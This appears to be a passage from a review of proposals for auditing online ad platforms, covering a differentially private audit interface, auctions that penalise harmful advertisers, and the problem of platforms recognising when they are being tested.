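Suppose the auditor uploads 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and the platform gives a high score to 400 of the men and 340 of the women. After adding noise, it might report 391 and 352, shrinking the gap from 6 percentage points to 3.9. The auditor can compensate with a larger sample, because the noise stays the same size however many people are in the group. If the noise accounted for half of the error the auditor could tolerate, sampling error would have to be half as large, which takes four times as many people. Imana and colleagues find that an auditor of job ads would typically need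 about 4 times as many people as without the noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many. Each further question about the same people weakens their privacy protection, so an auditor could not keep asking indefinitely.

Platforms already protect privacy in less systematic ways, which can obstruct auditors without protecting users very well. LinkedIn, for example, does not give advertisers size estimates for audiences under 300 people. Imana and colleagues got around this limit in their job-ad study by combining several queries, which is one reason they recommended formal privacy protection instead.

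No platform had built the proposed interface when Imana and colleagues published it. They intended it as a practical way to give researchers the access that laws such as the Digital Services Act require. The design protects users from the auditor, but the auditor still has to trust the platform to run its real model and report the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues admit this is a strong assumption, but they argue that legal penalties and the risk of bad publicity would discourage cheating. They also argue that corporate accounts are useful even though some companies commit fraud.

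Penalties are less effective against honest mistakes. Facebook once accidentally gave academics faulty data, which undermined the research that used it. A zero-knowledge proof could help by showing that the scores came from a model the platform had committed to, but the auditor would still need evidence that the platform used the same model for real ads.

### Audited auctions

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes audits of advertisers rather than platforms. Under the proposal, auctions would take account of the harm that ads do to people who neither buy nor sell them, such as the victims of a medical scam.

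Suppose a scammer would pay $2 for an ad slot, and the ad would do $3 of harm. A small charity would pay $1, and its ad would do $1 of good. An ordinary auction sells the slot to the scammer, which leaves society $1 worse off overall, when the charity's ad would have left it $2 better off.

Under the proposal, the auctioneer audits some advertisers after the auction and penalises those whose ads do harm. One version penalises only advertisers who won a slot. The scammer values a slot at $2, so it will not bid if it expects a $3 penalty for winning one. The charity will bid $2 if it expects a $1 reward. Parker and colleagues prove that when expected penalties and rewards exactly match the harm and good done, the auction chooses the ads that are best for society.

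The main theory leaves out the cost of audits because, in principle, an auctioneer could audit almost nobody and threaten enormous fines. In practice, somebody would have to pay for the audits. If the platform paid, it would be spending money to fine advertisers, who are its own customers.

Inaccurate audits could also make matters worse. Parker and colleagues consider an auctioneer that audits one advertiser in ten and fines half of the harmful advertisers it audits, but also 40 per cent of the beneficial ones. A scammer that values the slot at $2 has a 5 per cent chance of being fined, so only a fine above $40 will deter it. A charity that values the slot at $1 has a 4 per cent chance, so any fine above $25 will drive it out. Any fine large enough to deter the scammer will therefore drive out the charity too.

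The evidence consists of proofs and simulations. Parker and colleagues collected 11,853 posts from X with user-written notes about whether they were misleading. They estimated each post's harm from the notes, and its value to an advertiser from likes, replies, reposts and clicks. Many of the posts were probably not ads, and the notes mainly capture misinformation. Purely as an illustration, the team estimates the potential benefit at $1 million to $10 million a month for political ads on one large platform.

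The proposal also assumes that the auctioneer follows its own rules. For a single ad slot, the proposal's auction works like a second-price auction, so the platform could still invent a $9 bid. The proposal might help reduce scam ads, but an advertiser could not use it to check the platform.

### Tests the system can recognise

A system may behave differently when it or the company running it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The difference can also be unintentional. For example, an auditor's new advertising account has no history, so a platform's model may make worse predictions for it than for an established shop's account.

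Platforms could recognise many outside audits. Imana and colleagues point out that researchers publish their methods, including the North Carolina voter lists they use to build audiences and sometimes the accounts they advertise from. Facebook has already shut down accounts that a New York University project used to study its ads. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by running them without warning and using ordinary-looking ads, new audiences and accounts that already have a history. But if auditors used the interface that Imana and colleagues propose, the platform would know that every query was part of an audit.

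Proofs on request have this weakness too, but the platform could remedy it fairly simply by committing to a full day's auction records before the auditor chose which ones to examine. If the records showed that the platform had charged the wrong price in 1 per cent of auctions, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors.

This would not reveal an invented bid, because the false record would be consistent with the price. To find one, the auditor needs records from someone other than the platform. A safe deviation is safe only if each bidder checks its results alone. If the three advertisers in the earlier auction gave their bid records to an independent firm, the firm could see that none of them had bid $9, without revealing their bids to one another.
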